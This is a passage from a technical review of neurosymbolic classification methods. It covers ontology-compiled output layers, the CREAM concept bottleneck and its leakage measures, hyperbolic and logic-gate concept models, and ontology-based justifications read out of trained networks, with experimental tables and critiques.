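Because the layer scores whole combinations, it also avoids the unwarranted confidence that van Krieken and colleagues found with independent scores. But a small circuit can't represent every dependency between concepts. In the second line of the bird circuit, Fish and Swims have separate weights, so the network can't represent that they are either both true or both false. Ahmed and colleagues add more sum units to capture such dependencies. The extra units generally break determinism, so the program has to approximate the search for the most probable combination.

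On the small grid and the sushi rankings from Xu and colleagues' work, the layer's answers were entirely correct 37.6% and 20.8% of the time, compared with 28.5% and 15.0% for the semantic loss. Ahmed and colleagues also tested it on maps from the computer game Warcraft II, where a network had to find the cheapest path across a 12 × 12 grid:

| Model | Valid paths | Entirely correct | Individual grid squares correct |
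|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 56.9% | 55.0% | 97.7% |
| Semantic loss | 61.2% | 59.4% | 97.7% |
| Semantic probabilistic layer | 100% | 78.2% | 96.3% |

The layer found far more correct paths but got slightly fewer individual squares right, the same trade-off as in the example of the animal on the lake. Ahmed and colleagues note that scoring each value separately favours models that treat the outputs as independent.

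The figures also imply that about 97% of the plain network's valid paths were correct, so an engineer could have used validity to decide which of its answers to trust. All of the layer's paths are valid, including the wrong ones, so checking validity can't reveal its mistakes. Many of those wrong paths are nearly optimal, which may be good enough for a game.

A model whose predictions always obey the rules can still have very low accuracy. Ahmed and colleagues compared their layer with an earlier hard-constraint method, HMCNN, on twelve datasets whose classes form a hierarchy. Both methods' predictions were always consistent with the hierarchy. But on the eight gene-function datasets, HMCNN got every class right between 1.4% and 5.4% of the time, and the layer between 1.9% and 8.0%. These datasets have many classes and few examples, which makes it hard to get every class right.

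### Compiling a description logic ontology

Ahmed and colleagues' rules concern the properties of one thing at a time. Ontologies also contain roles, which are relations between two things, such as one artist influencing another. Lazzari and colleagues, whose work supplied the Dischord Records example, extended the approach to ontologies with roles.

Their circuit describes two individuals at once. Its inputs represent which concepts apply to each individual and which roles connect them. The circuit evaluates to 0 for a forbidden combination, such as a record label influencing a band. Some axioms also require a partner to exist. For example, if every artist had to be signed to a label, an artist could belong to an allowed pair only if another allowed pair connected the same kind of artist to a label. The compilation program therefore starts with too many pairs and repeatedly removes those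 whose individuals lack the partners they need, until no more can be removed.

Lazzari and colleagues use the resulting circuit for both a soft and a hard constraint. The soft constraint is the semantic loss, which uses the circuit to compute the probability that the predictions satisfy the ontology. The hard constraint is the semantic probabilistic layer, which uses the circuit to produce the predictions.

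Lazzari and colleagues tested both on synthetic data. A program generated an ontology with ten mutually disjoint concepts, five roles and random restrictions on which concepts each role can connect. It left out subsumption axioms, because combining these with disjointness can produce an ontology that nothing satisfies. The researchers then sampled 100 individuals from the circuit and added noise to turn their yes-or-no descriptions into numbers. After training on 1,000 examples, the networks had to recover the concepts of two individuals and the roles between them.

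The table gives results for noise with an "identity covariance", meaning the noise in each number is independent and has a standard deviation of 1. That standard deviation is as large as the difference between a no (0) and a yes (1), so the task is hard. Each figure is an average over three runs, and the results for the semantic loss are given as a range because Lazzari and colleagues tried three weights for it.

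| Model | Consistent | Entirely correct |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.291 | 0.134 |
| DeepProbLog | 1.000 | 0.030 |
| Semantic loss | 0.978–0.993 | 0.132–0.136 |
| Semantic probabilistic layer | 1.000 | 0.219 |

DeepProbLog connects neural networks to programs in the logic programming language Prolog. Its answers were always consistent, but only 3% were entirely correct, far fewer than with the plain network. The low score may be due more to this particular program than to DeepProbLog in general, because Lazzari and colleagues had no simple way to translate description logic into Prolog and had to design the program around their generated ontology. The semantic loss made almost every answer consistent without making more of them correct. The semantic probabilistic layer made every answer consistent and improved accuracy, but 78% of its answers still contained at least one error.

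With three other kinds of noise, the layer's answers were entirely correct in 50.0%, 25.6% and 29.1% of cases, compared with 30.6%, 6.1% and 16.4% for the plain network. On two of these datasets, the plain network's reported consistency is hard to believe because it is lower than its share of entirely correct answers (0.7% against 6.1%, and 13.3% against 16.4%). This should be impossible, because the correct answers were sampled from the ontology's own circuit and are therefore consistent. The layer's gain in consistency may be smaller than reported, but its gain in accuracy does not depend on the consistency figures.

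In a second experiment, Lazzari and colleagues supplied the concepts of both individuals, so the network had to predict only the roles. With identity covariance, the plain network was now consistent in 77.1% of cases. The semantic loss no longer helped, with consistency between 76.7% and 77.0%. The layer remained fully consistent and raised the share of entirely correct answers from 14.5% to 23.1%.

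The layer uses the supplied facts by discarding every combination that conflicts with them and rescaling the rest. A user could correct a single concept in the same way. If someone confirms that the animal on the lake swims, the layer discards "Bird only", and the probabilities of the other two combinations rise from 0.35 and 0.20 to 0.64 and 0.36. The probability of Bird falls from 0.65 to 0.36, and that of Waterbird rises from 0.20 to 0.36. In the egret bottleneck, correcting the yellow-bill concept left the contradictory black-bill concept at 0.9. The rules let a correction to one concept update the others, but the new values still depend on the network's original probabilities, which may be wrong.

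### The cost of compilation

Lazzari and colleagues describe scalability as the main limitation of their method. In their measurements, the number of clauses grew exponentially with the size of the ontology, and the time and memory needed to compile clauses into a circuit can also grow exponentially with the number of clauses. They tried ontologies with 5, 10 or 25 concepts and 5 or 25 roles, and some did not finish within the ten minutes allowed for each. Newer compilers may do better than the old one they used, but their ontologies were tiny compared with the 997 classes in the ChEBI experiment.

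Compilation happens only once, and the finished circuit is fast. Lazzari and colleagues ran it on a graphics processor to check large collections of facts, and it was almost a thousand times faster than two standard reasoning programs. Those programs also support richer logics, so the comparison mainly shows how well a compiled circuit handles large amounts of data.

The amount of computation depends on the type of rule as well as the number of concepts. Ledaguenel, Hudelot and Khouadjia (2024), in *A Complexity Map of Probabilistic Reasoning for Neurosymbolic Classification Techniques*, observe that most papers in this field use toy tasks, such as ranking four items, which are too small to show how much computation the rules can require. Classification tasks can have thousands of classes, and iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, has 5,089. Some kinds of rule remain manageable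 at that scale. For example, Ahmed and colleagues' layer handled a hierarchy of 4,130 classes.

Circuits are also not always the best tool. Ledaguenel and colleagues show that a program can efficiently find the most probable matching (a set of pairs in which no item appears twice), even though the rule for a valid matching has no compact circuit with the decomposability that these methods need. If a designer needs only one allowed answer, a specialised search may therefore work where compilation fails, but it would not by itself provide the total probability Z that the layer needs for training.

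### What happens when an axiom is wrong

A hard constraint enforces a false axiom no matter how much evidence contradicts it. The annotators marked the duck asleep on a lawn as Bird and Waterbird but not Swims. The ontology forbids that combination, but the definition is false under the annotators' reading of Swims.

If a designer trains a semantic probabilistic layer on this picture, the correct combination has a probability of 0. The loss is −log 0, which is infinite, and no change to the network's weights can reduce it. The designer has to remove the picture, change its labels or fix the axiom.

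The conflict is harder to notice with Konstantinov and Utkin's method, because its loss compares each marginal with its own label. The label is 0 for Swims and 1 for Waterbird, but the polytope never allows the Waterbird marginal to exceed the Swims marginal. With equal weight on each label, the loss is lowest when both marginals are 0.5. Training therefore runs without an error message, and the network learns to predict 0.5 for both concepts when it sees a duck on a lawn, however clear the picture is.

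*Improving Neural-based Classification with Logical Background Knowledge* (2024) proposes training the network normally and applying the rules only when it makes predictions. This avoids the infinite loss, but the false axiom still changes the answer. Suppose the network has learned the annotators' labels well and gives the duck 0.95 for Bird, 0 for Fish, 0.05 for Swims and 0.9 for Waterbird. Treated as independent, these scores give the correct but forbidden combination a probability of 0.81. The rules discard it and rescale what is left:

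| Allowed combination | Before the rules | After the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Bird only | 0.090 | 0.65 |
| Bird, Swims and Waterbird | 0.043 | 0.31 |
| No bird | 0.005 | 0.04 |

The output is now "Bird only". The probability of Waterbird has fallen from 0.9 to 0.31, and the network, which had all four values right, now has one wrong. A user who sees only the final answer gets a consistent description with a fairly high probability.

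The total before rescaling, Z, is only 0.14 here, which could show an engineer that the network's predictions conflict with the rules. A low Z is a useful warning only if the network was trained without the rules. When the layer is part of training, the loss does not discourage the network from giving probability to forbidden combinations, because the layer removes them anyway. A low Z may then not indicate a problem. In the version that places the weights directly on the rule circuit, the probabilities always add up to 1, so there is no Z to check.

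A soft constraint does less damage here. The semantic loss for the same scores is −ln 0.14, or about 2, so with a weight of 0.01 it adds only 0.02 to the total loss. The labels can then easily outweigh the false axiom. Lazzari and colleagues therefore recommend small weights when an ontology's knowledge is unreliable.

Mistakes of this kind are easy to make. Konstantinov and Utkin illustrate their method with the rule that a bird with a red head and a dagger-shaped or all-purpose bill is a red-headed woodpecker. The other species in their example, the European green woodpecker, has a red crown. If an annotator recorded a green woodpecker as having a red head and a dagger-shaped bill, no allowed combination would fit it, and the output would have to be wrong about the species, the head or the bill.

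Large collections of facts contain many such conflicts. *Disjointness Violations in Wikidata* (2024) found about 47,000 violations of a single disjointness between classes in that public knowledge base. A hard constraint helps if the facts are wrong, as when a careless annotator marks an animal as both a bird and a fish, but it does harm if the axiom is wrong. Before building the axioms into a model, a designer can run the circuit on every fully labelled training example and inspect those for which it outputs 0.

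## Exclusive and hierarchical concepts inside the CREAM bottleneck

Compiling an ontology into an output layer guarantees consistency, but it takes more computation as the ontology grows. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) avoids compilation with the Concept Reasoning Model (CREAM), a concept bottleneck model whose designer supplies a graph and lists groups of mutually exclusive concepts. An arrow in the graph from one concept to another, or from a concept to a label, lets the first influence the second. Training CREAM took between one and two and a half times as long as training an ordinary CBM.

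### From a graph to a set of masks

CREAM's main test case is Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small grey pictures of clothing and accessories in ten classes. The dataset has no concept labels, so Kalampalikis and colleagues took eight concepts from an existing hierarchy of garments:

- Clothes, which divides into Tops (T-shirt, pullover, shirt), Bottoms (trousers), Dresses (dress) and Outers (coat)
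- Goods, which divides into Accessories (bag) and Shoes (sandal, sneaker, ankle boot)

A pretrained network with fixed weights turns the picture into a list of numbers, which a trainable linear layer converts into a new list. Each concept has a few numbers in the new list, and the rest go to an optional side channel. The model computes each concept's raw score from that concept's numbers and those of any concept with an arrow to it. For example, it computes the raw score for Tops from the numbers for Tops and Clothes.

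A mask of zeros and ones multiplies the layer's weights, so any link missing from the graph has a weight of zero throughout training. Changing the numbers for Shoes therefore cannot change the raw score for Tops. A second mask does the same between concepts and labels. In an ordinary CBM, the label "T-shirt" would receive all eight concept scores, but in CREAM it receives only the score for Tops. Clothes and Goods have no arrows to any label, so they can affect the predicted label only through the narrower concepts.

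CREAM applies a softmax within each group of mutually exclusive concepts and a sigmoid to every other concept. Clothes and Goods form one group, and the six narrower concepts form the other. Tops and Shoes therefore can't both score above 0.5. In the egret example, a softmax over bill colours would have prevented the contradiction. The softmax also restores some of the dependence that the mask removed, because the final score for Tops falls when the raw score for Shoes rises.

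The masks control which paths information can take through the model, but not what that information is. All the reserved numbers come from the same picture, so the numbers for Tops could also encode whether the item has laces. Kalampalikis and colleagues checked for this by measuring correlations. On the clothing pictures, the numbers for one concept correlated strongly with each other and with those of related concepts, such as Goods and Shoes, but only weakly with the rest. On bird photographs, they found no particular pattern.

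### What an arrow from parent to child does

An ontology would link Tops to Clothes with the subsumption axiom Tops ⊑ Clothes, which means that every top is clothing. CREAM's arrow from Clothes to Tops is much weaker, because it merely lets the model use the numbers reserved for Clothes when it scores Tops.

With one reserved number per concept, z, the raw score is

Tops = w₁ × z(Clothes) + w₂ × z(Tops) + b,

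where training sets the weights w₁ and w₂ and the constant b. Suppose that both weights are 1, b is 0, z(Clothes) is 0 and z(Tops) is 4. The raw score for Tops is then 4. If the other five concepts in its group have raw scores of 0, the softmax gives Tops 0.92. If Clothes has a raw score of 0 and Goods has 3, the softmax for that group gives Clothes 0.05 and Goods 0.95. The model has predicted a top that isn't clothing, and both exclusive groups are in order. Training could even make w₁ negative, in which case evidence for clothing would count against tops.

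Kalampalikis and colleagues also write CREAM's relations in description logic notation. The exclusive pair becomes Clothes ⊓ Goods ⊑ ⊥, which the softmax enforces on thresholded predictions. For the hierarchy they write Tops ← z(Clothes) ⊓ z(Tops). The terms on the right are the model's internal numbers, not the concepts Clothes and Tops, so the expression specifies which inputs the model may use and is not a definition axiom, though it looks like one.

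An intervention experiment suggests that the trained model hardly used the parent's numbers. Normally, correcting a concept in CREAM changes only the label. To make a correction to Clothes also change Tops, the researchers calculated the internal number that would produce the corrected score. If Goods has a raw score of 2 and a user sets Clothes to 0.95, the raw score for Clothes must be ln(0.95/0.05) + 2, or about 4.9. Dividing this by the weight gives a new z(Clothes), from which the model recomputes Tops and then the label.

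Correcting Clothes and Goods in this way left label accuracy almost unchanged, and it improved only once the researchers began correcting the narrower concepts. They attribute the small effect partly to the backward calculation, which can produce negative numbers that the network does not allow, and partly to the negligible influence of parent concepts on child concepts. They recommend correcting the narrower concepts directly.

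This limits what a user can conclude from the graph. A missing arrow means that the model has no direct path between two nodes, but an arrow shows only that a path exists. The explanation "a shirt, because it is a top, because it is clothing" follows the arrows, but the link between clothing and top may have contributed nothing to the prediction.

### Leakage when the concepts are incomplete

The eight clothing concepts single out only four of the ten equally common classes, namely trousers, dresses, coats and bags. For the other six, they narrow the answer to three possibilities, so a model can guess correctly at most a third of the time. Its highest possible accuracy is 40% + 60%/3 = 60%.

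An ordinary CBM reached 91.2% on these pictures. The additional 31 points must come from information that the concepts' names don't describe. When Kalampalikis and colleagues replaced more and more of the model's concept scores with the true values, its accuracy fell towards 60%, as expected if the corrections were removing leaked information.

They define leakage as surplus accuracy:

Λ = max(model's accuracy − best accuracy with true concepts, 0).

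To see which part of CREAM reduces it, they removed the side channel, then switched the masks and the softmax on and off. The table gives label accuracy, with the surplus in percentage points in brackets.

| Masks in use | Separate sigmoids | Softmax within exclusive groups |
|---|---|---|
| Concept-concept only | 90.28% (30.28) | 67.60% (7.60) |
| Concept-label only | 57.31% (0) | 57.32% (0) |
| Both | 57.41% (0) | 57.10% (0) |

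With only the concept-concept mask, the model leaked about as much as an ordinary CBM. Adding exclusivity removed three quarters of the surplus accuracy from leakage. The size of this effect is uncertain because accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 7.8 points, slightly more than the remaining surplus.

Exclusivity probably helps because it increases the loss from leaking. Suppose a model marks shirts by giving them a score of 0.3 for Outers. With separate sigmoids, it can still score Tops at 0.99, and the logarithmic losses for the two concepts add up to 0.37. With a softmax, Tops can score at most 0.7, which raises the total to at least 0.71. Leakage is still possible with a softmax, however. A model could give every top a score of 0.9 for Tops and put the remaining 0.1 on Outers for shirts, on Dresses for pullovers and on Bottoms for T-shirts. The thresholded concepts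 would satisfy every exclusivity axiom, but a label predictor that receives all the scores could distinguish the three garments.

The concept-label mask blocks that route, because the label "shirt" no longer receives the scores for Outers, Dresses and Bottoms. The mask alone brought the surplus to zero, with or without exclusivity. Kalampalikis and colleagues conclude that CREAM allows only the intended flows of information and so limits leakage by design.

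However, information can also leak through the connections that CREAM permits. In the earlier garment example, the score for "top" was enough to separate T-shirts, pullovers and shirts, and CREAM's mask permits that path. The architecture therefore does not rule out this leak, although the ablation shows that the trained model did not use it well enough to exceed 60%.

*Concept Flow Models* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect less leakage when each decision can use only a few concepts. Its model arranges the classes in a tree and gives each branching point its own small set of concepts. An ordinary bottleneck can recover everything it needs from meaningless random concepts once their number is roughly proportional to the length of the image's feature vector. In a tree with m branching points, each point needs that many, so the total is m times as large. This makes it harder for a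 model to succeed with meaningless concepts, but a well-chosen concept's score can still carry extra information.

### Zero surplus and hidden leakage

A surplus of zero means the model did no better than the best predictor with true concepts. The model may still have used information beyond the concepts, since mistakes elsewhere can cancel the benefit of a leak. Suppose a model gets the concepts wrong for one garment in ten and always mislabels those garments. Without leakage it would reach 54%. If leaked information raised this to 57%, the formula would still give zero.

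In CREAM's case, the concept errors are too few for this to have much effect. The model with both masks and exclusivity got 99.07% of concept values right. Each picture has eight concepts, so if each mistaken garment has two wrong values (one concept wrongly on and another wrongly off), about 3.7% of the garments have a wrong concept. Misclassifying those garments would lower the accuracy of a model without leakage from 60% to between 56.3% and 58.8%, depending on which garments they are. The reported 57.1% is in that range. This estimate is rough, but it supports the claim that the masked model gained little from leakage on these pictures.

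The formula also misses leaked information that doesn't improve accuracy. For example, the score for Tops might vary with sleeve length even if the label predictor makes little use of that variation. A user could still misread a score of 0.6 as doubt about whether a T-shirt is a top.

A more serious limitation is that surplus accuracy can reveal leakage only where the true concepts leave the label uncertain. Kalampalikis and colleagues made a second, complete version of the clothing data by adding three concepts for the season in which people wear an item. The true concepts then identify every class, so the ceiling rises to 100% and no model can exceed it. The same is true of the CUB birds with species-level labels, so Λ cannot detect the species recognition that Saralajew and colleagues inferred in standard models. Kalampalikis and colleagues therefore based their test on the incomplete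 clothing data, the only one of their datasets where a model without a side channel exceeded the ceiling.

### A side channel under dropout

Blocking the leak left CREAM misclassifying 43% of the clothing. Its side channel explicitly supplies the missing information by producing one number for each class, which the label predictor adds to the evidence from the concepts.

Unrestricted, such a channel could make the concepts irrelevant. Kalampalikis and colleagues therefore drop the whole channel at random during training, with a probability p that the designer chooses. At p = 0.9, the value they used for the incomplete clothing data, the model predicts from the concepts alone in nine out of ten training steps on average.

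Kalampalikis and colleagues introduce Concept Channel Importance (CCI) to measure how much the predictions then depend on the concepts. It uses Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing a joint result among its contributors. Suppose the concepts alone would lower the prediction loss by 1.4, the side channel alone by 1.8, and both together by 2.0. The concepts contribute 1.4 if they come first but only 0.2 if they are added after the side channel, for an average of 0.8. Similarly, the side channel contributes 1.8 or 0.6, for an average of 1.2. CCI is the concepts' share of the total, 0.8/2.0 = 0.4. Kalampalikis and colleagues want a CCI above 0.5, so that the concepts contribute more than the side channel, and would increase the dropout for this model.

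Adding the side channel raised accuracy on the incomplete clothing data from 57.1% to 92.4%, close to an ordinary network's 92.7%, and CCI was 0.80. Shuffling the channel's values between pictures lowered accuracy by 35 points, to roughly its level without the channel. The channel's output was nearly constant for trousers and dresses, which the concepts identify, and varied most for classes such as T-shirts, shirts and ankle boots.

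This split is sensible, but an average of 0.80 guarantees little about any single picture. The concepts explain the answer for trousers, but for a shirt they explain only why the model narrowed the choice to three kinds of top. The side channel then determines the final choice in a way nobody can inspect.

CCI also counts everything that passes through the concept scores as a contribution from the concepts. An ordinary CBM has no side channel, so its CCI would be 1, yet it had a surplus of 31 points on the same clothing data. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) proposes a different measure, the Sidechannel Independence Score, based on a "bottleneck mode" in which the model's predictions depend only on the concepts. This mode removes the side channel's influence but not any leakage in the concept scores.

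Kalampalikis and colleagues then removed groups of concepts from the bird data. Accuracy stayed nearly the same when they removed up to 55% of the concepts. With a dropout probability of 0.8, CCI stayed above 0.5 even when only about a tenth of the concepts remained. They present this as evidence that a model can remain interpretable with very few concepts. That may be right, but so few attributes could also supply more than half of the evidence for 200 species by leaking extra information about the species.

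### The trade-off on birds

The 112 CUB attributes form 27 exclusive groups, such as tail colour. In CREAM's graph for CUB, attributes of the same type can influence each other, so the colours of all body parts are connected. Every attribute also has an arrow to every species, so the concept-label mask, which alone eliminated the surplus on clothing, blocks nothing here.

| Model | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy |
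|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | 80.90% | 73.76% |
| CREAM without side channel | 85.66% | 71.13% |
| CREAM with side channel | 86.83% | 72.90% |
| Stochastic CBM | 90.28% | 70.55% |
| Autoregressive CBM | 94.15% | 66.98% |
| Ordinary network | – | 74.91% |

Without its side channel, CREAM predicted concepts almost five percentage points more accurately than the ordinary CBM, but species 2.6 points less accurately. The stochastic CBM models correlations between concepts, and the autoregressive CBM predicts concepts one after another. Among the four models without a side channel, species accuracy fell as concept accuracy rose. This would be expected if the ordinary CBM gained some of its species accuracy by using concept scores to carry other information. But the stochastic and autoregressive models pass yes-or-no values to the label predictor, which can itself lower accuracy.

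The concept accuracies are surprisingly low, since Koh and colleagues' models reached about 97% on the same attributes and always answering "no" would give about 90%. Kalampalikis and colleagues may calculate concept accuracy differently, or training may have favored label accuracy over concept accuracy. Either way, the five-point gain shows that CREAM did better than a CBM in this experiment, but it doesn't show that CREAM's concepts are well grounded.

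Exclusive groups had a clearer benefit for interventions, because a user can correct all the concepts in a group together. Correcting about 20 groups improved CREAM's species accuracy as much as correcting almost 90 individual concepts.

### Passing a correction down a hierarchy

In CREAM, correcting a parent concept barely affected its child concepts. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes, 2026) presents HypCBM, a model designed to pass corrections from parent to child. HypCBM needs no concept labels. It uses a vision-language model to place pictures and phrases in hyperbolic space, a curved space whose volume grows exponentially with distance from the centre. This leaves room for a tree, whose branches also multiply with depth.

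Each concept has a cone that opens away from the centre. The more general the concept, the closer it lies to the centre and the wider its cone. A picture activates a concept if it falls inside the concept's cone, and the concept's score is higher the deeper inside the picture lies. A linear layer then predicts the label from these scores.

If a user switches off a concept, the model also switches off every concept inside that concept's cone. In one example, the model had mistaken a locker room for a server room. Switching off "electrical equipment" also switched off "circuit breaker" and "technical equipment", which corrected the label. The label stayed wrong when the other two concepts were not switched off as well. However, the hierarchy comes from the vision-language model, and an ontologist might not accept it. Technical equipment is arguably the broader category, so it should not have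 been a child of electrical equipment.

HypCBM's scores are not always hierarchically consistent, although Uyterlinde and colleagues describe them as consistent by construction. To measure consistency, they took child-parent pairs such as school and building from WordNet, a database of English words and their relations, and counted how often the parent concept was active when the child was. At the cone widths chosen for their accuracy experiments, this happened 54% of the time on SUN397, a set of scene images, and 75% on ImageNet, versus 43% and 59% for a comparable bottleneck without cones. With the narrowest cones they tested, HypCBM's rates fell to 17% and 33%.

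The child's cone does not nest perfectly inside the parent's, so an image can fall inside the cone for "school" but outside the one for "building". The geometry makes contradictions less common, and the correction rule handles one kind when a user intervenes. Without a correction, the model can still predict "school" without predicting "building".

### Logic gates over unrestricted concepts

*LogicCBMs* (Vemuri, Bellamkonda and colleagues, 2025) leaves the concept predictor as it is and adds a layer of logic units between the concepts and the label. Each unit receives two concept scores and learns which of 16 logical operations to apply. The operations are fuzzy formulas, such as ab for "a and b" and a + b − 2ab for "either a or b but not both". A linear layer then adds up the results for each class. One learned unit for the grasshopper sparrow is true if the bird's main colour is grey or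 its belly is olive, but not both.

These formulas resemble the fuzzy penalties on ChEBI, but they describe patterns in the concepts that help to predict the label and don't make the concepts consistent. If a network scores Bird at 0.88 and Fish at 0.73, a disjointness penalty would push the scores apart during training. A LogicCBM unit for "Bird and Fish" outputs 0.64, and that output can have a positive weight for a class. A unit that computes "school implies building" outputs a low value when a picture breaks the rule, but it doesn't change either score.

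On the CUB birds, LogicCBM reached 81.1%, compared with 75.2% for an ordinary CBM. It also recovered the correct rule on artificial pictures whose classes were logical combinations of shapes. The results on birds give less reason to believe the learned rules:

- Pairing concepts at random worked as well as learning which ones to pair.
- Multiplying the weight of the concept loss by ten reduced accuracy from 81.6% to 47.2%, so the high accuracy depended on concept scores that training had barely tied to their labels.
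- A LogicCBM trained directly on the true concept labels, with no pictures, reached only 64%.

If the model's predictions depended only on the concepts, true concept values should work about as well as predicted ones. The predicted scores do 17 points better. Noisy annotations or differences in training may explain some of this gap, but leakage would produce a gap like this.

Some of the concept names also look wrong. Vemuri and colleagues list a red belly, red wings and a blue back among the attributes of the black-footed albatross, a dark brown seabird. As in an ordinary CBM, the last step is faithful only to the concept scores, so a rule about an olive belly is of little use to a reader if the score with that name responds to something else.

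## Reading ontology concepts out of a trained network to justify its output

An engineer has to design a concept bottleneck model around its concepts before training it. Many networks already in use have no concept outputs, and replacing them may be impractical. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite (2021), in *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI*, proposed a way to explain such a network without changing it. Small extra classifiers read concepts from the network's internal activations, and a reasoning program then tries to derive the network's answer from those concepts and an ontology. The derivation can be correct even if the network reached its answer another way.

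### Mapping networks for pictures of trains

The test pictures show simple drawings of trains. A wagon with a circle inside is a passenger car, a wagon containing only other shapes is a freight wagon, and a wagon with two walls on each side is a reinforced car. An ontology sorts the trains into types, using axioms such as these:

- TypeA ≡ WarTrain ⊔ EmptyTrain
- ∃has.ReinforcedCar ⊓ ∃has.PassengerCar ⊑ WarTrain
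- TypeB ≡ PassengerTrain ⊔ LongFreightTrain
- LongFreightTrain ≡ LongTrain ⊓ FreightTrain

The symbol ⊔ means "or", and ∃has.ReinforcedCar stands for everything that has at least one reinforced car.

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite trained three image networks, one each for Types A, B and C. Each learned from 25,000 pictures labelled only by whether they belonged to its type, and each classified about 99% of new pictures correctly. Training used neither the ontology nor any labels for wagons.

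For each concept, they then trained a mapping network, which is a probe on the main network's activations. It has either one neuron or three small layers, and the layered version can pick up combinations of activations that a linear probe would miss. They trained each mapping network on 800 pictures labeled for the concept and used another 200 to help select the final version.

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite expected this to work for concepts relevant to the network's task, and they defined relevance using the ontology. A concept is relevant to Type A if some set of facts doesn't establish Type A alone but does once the concept is added, without causing a contradiction. For example, a passenger car isn't enough to make a train Type A, but a passenger car and a reinforced car are, so "has a reinforced car" is relevant.

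Relevant concepts were generally the easiest to read. No mapping network could detect whether a train had a car with an open roof, which is irrelevant to all three types. But "long train" was readable from the Type C network despite being irrelevant to Type C, because most of the Type C trains in the dataset happened to be long.

A mapping network could start with more than 10,000 activations, but a search for smaller inputs showed that 5% of them were enough on average. For "war train", four activations gave an accuracy of 99.3%, compared with 97.2% for all 10,480. Across the three networks, the 12 mapping networks built from these smaller inputs had accuracies between 92.6% and 99.4%. Mapping networks usually did better than networks trained to find the same concepts directly from the pictures, especially with few labelled examples.

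To check whether the readings were grounded, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite moved a grey square across each picture and recorded how the mapping network's output changed. The output for "passenger car" fell when the square covered the wagon with the circle. In a picture with two long wagons, the output for "long wagon" fell only when the square partly covered both. They inspected 1,200 maps of these changes by eye and could make sense of 94% of them given the concept.

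### From a picture to a set of axioms

A justification is a minimal set of axioms and observed concepts that entails the network's output. "Minimal" means that the output no longer follows if any member of the set is removed. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite give an example for a picture that the Type B network classified correctly:

1. The mapping networks answer yes to LongTrain and FreightTrain, and no to PassengerTrain.
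2. A train that is both long and a freight train is a LongFreightTrain, by the definition of that concept.
3. Every LongFreightTrain is Type B, by the definition of TypeB.

The justification consists of two observations and two definitions. It omits the observation that the train is not a passenger train, because that isn't needed to conclude that the train is Type B. If the train had also been a passenger train, that observation and the definition of TypeB would have formed a second justification. The reasoner could have found both justifications but could not have determined which, if either, matched the network's calculation.

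De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite looked for justifications of each network's output on 1,000 pictures, all showing trains of the type that network had learned to recognise. They counted a justification as correct if the mapping networks had read every concept in it correctly.

| Network | All justifications correct | Some correct | None correct | No justification found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 85.5% | 14.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
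| Type B | 94.2% | 2.1% | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| Type C | 90.6% | 8.9% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

These results are weak evidence of faithfulness, because almost any accurate network would score highly. The ontology's axioms match the labels, the network reproduces the labels 99% of the time, and the mapping networks rarely misidentify a concept. A derivation from the concepts will therefore usually reach the network's answer, however the network computed it. Classifiers that identify the concepts directly from the picture could produce much the same justifications without access to the network being explained.

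De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite acknowledge that their justifications are plausible accounts of how a network reached its output, not necessarily the actual ones. They compare this to describing a geometric figure in Cartesian or polar coordinates. However, two correct descriptions of a figure always agree, whereas a network may follow a rule that only partly overlaps with the ontology. If the Type C network relied on length, for instance, it would agree with the ontology on most pictures in the dataset but could fail on a short Type C train.

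### When no justification exists

Failing to find a justification can be more informative than finding one. Suppose the Type B network classifies a train as Type B, but the mapping networks give negative outputs for both PassengerTrain and LongTrain. The definitions then entail that the train is not Type B, so the Type B network, a mapping network or the ontology must be wrong.

The conclusion depends on which concepts have mapping networks. Without one for PassengerTrain, a negative answer for LongTrain would not determine the train's type, and the missing justification would show only that the list of concepts was too short. The experiment also did not measure how well missing justifications reveal a network's mistakes. It used only trains of the right type, which the networks rarely misclassified, so most of the failures probably came from misread concepts.

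Contradictory readings are also a problem, because a contradiction entails every statement in classical logic, so a reasoner could derive any output from them. For example, the mapping networks might detect both an empty train and a freight wagon when the ontology rules out that combination. An engineer therefore has to check the readings for consistency before asking for a justification. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite mention methods that restore consistency by removing as few observations as possible, and others that add the fewest observations needed to derive the output.

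### Learning the axioms from the network

The original method needs an existing ontology. *Looking Inside the Black-Box* (Ferreira, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) removed this requirement by having a program learn rules that predict the main network's output from the mapped concepts. Leite's slides on this work, *Logic Based Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022), report that rules about whole trains agreed with the networks' outputs about 99% of the time. Rules that used only concepts about wagons agreed 95% to 98% of the time on average.

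For Type A, the program learned the rule "a war train or an empty train" from the first set of concepts. The rule it learned from the second set simplifies to "a passenger car and a reinforced car, or neither a passenger car nor a freight wagon", which is the same condition in terms of wagons. Both rules fit the outputs well, so that fit cannot show whether the network first identifies a war train or goes directly from the wagons to the answer.

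### Adding logical relations to the readings

In *RevelioNN*, Agafonov and Ponomarev present a software library that can replace the separate mapping networks with a single network that takes activations from many layers at once and has an output for every concept. Training this network with the semantic loss discourages contradictory readings and also lets it learn from unlabelled images.

The main network does not change during this training, so any added consistency comes from the mapping network. If the main network's activity contains signs of both an empty train and a passenger car, separate mapping networks might detect both and expose the conflict. A mapping network trained with the rule is more likely to detect only one. Its outputs may be more accurate, but they are less useful for checking whether the main network has learned the rule.

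RevelioNN also passes each concept's probability to its reasoner and ranks the possible justifications. In an example with geometric shapes, a picture belongs to class C1 if it contains a star and an ellipse, or a star and a hexagon. Suppose the mapping network gives probabilities of 0.9 for the star, 0.8 for the ellipse and 0.1 for the hexagon. If these are independent, the justification with the ellipse has a probability of 0.72 and the one with the hexagon 0.09. The ranking reflects how likely the shapes are to be in the picture, but the main network could still have relied on something else.

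### Asking a network about zebras

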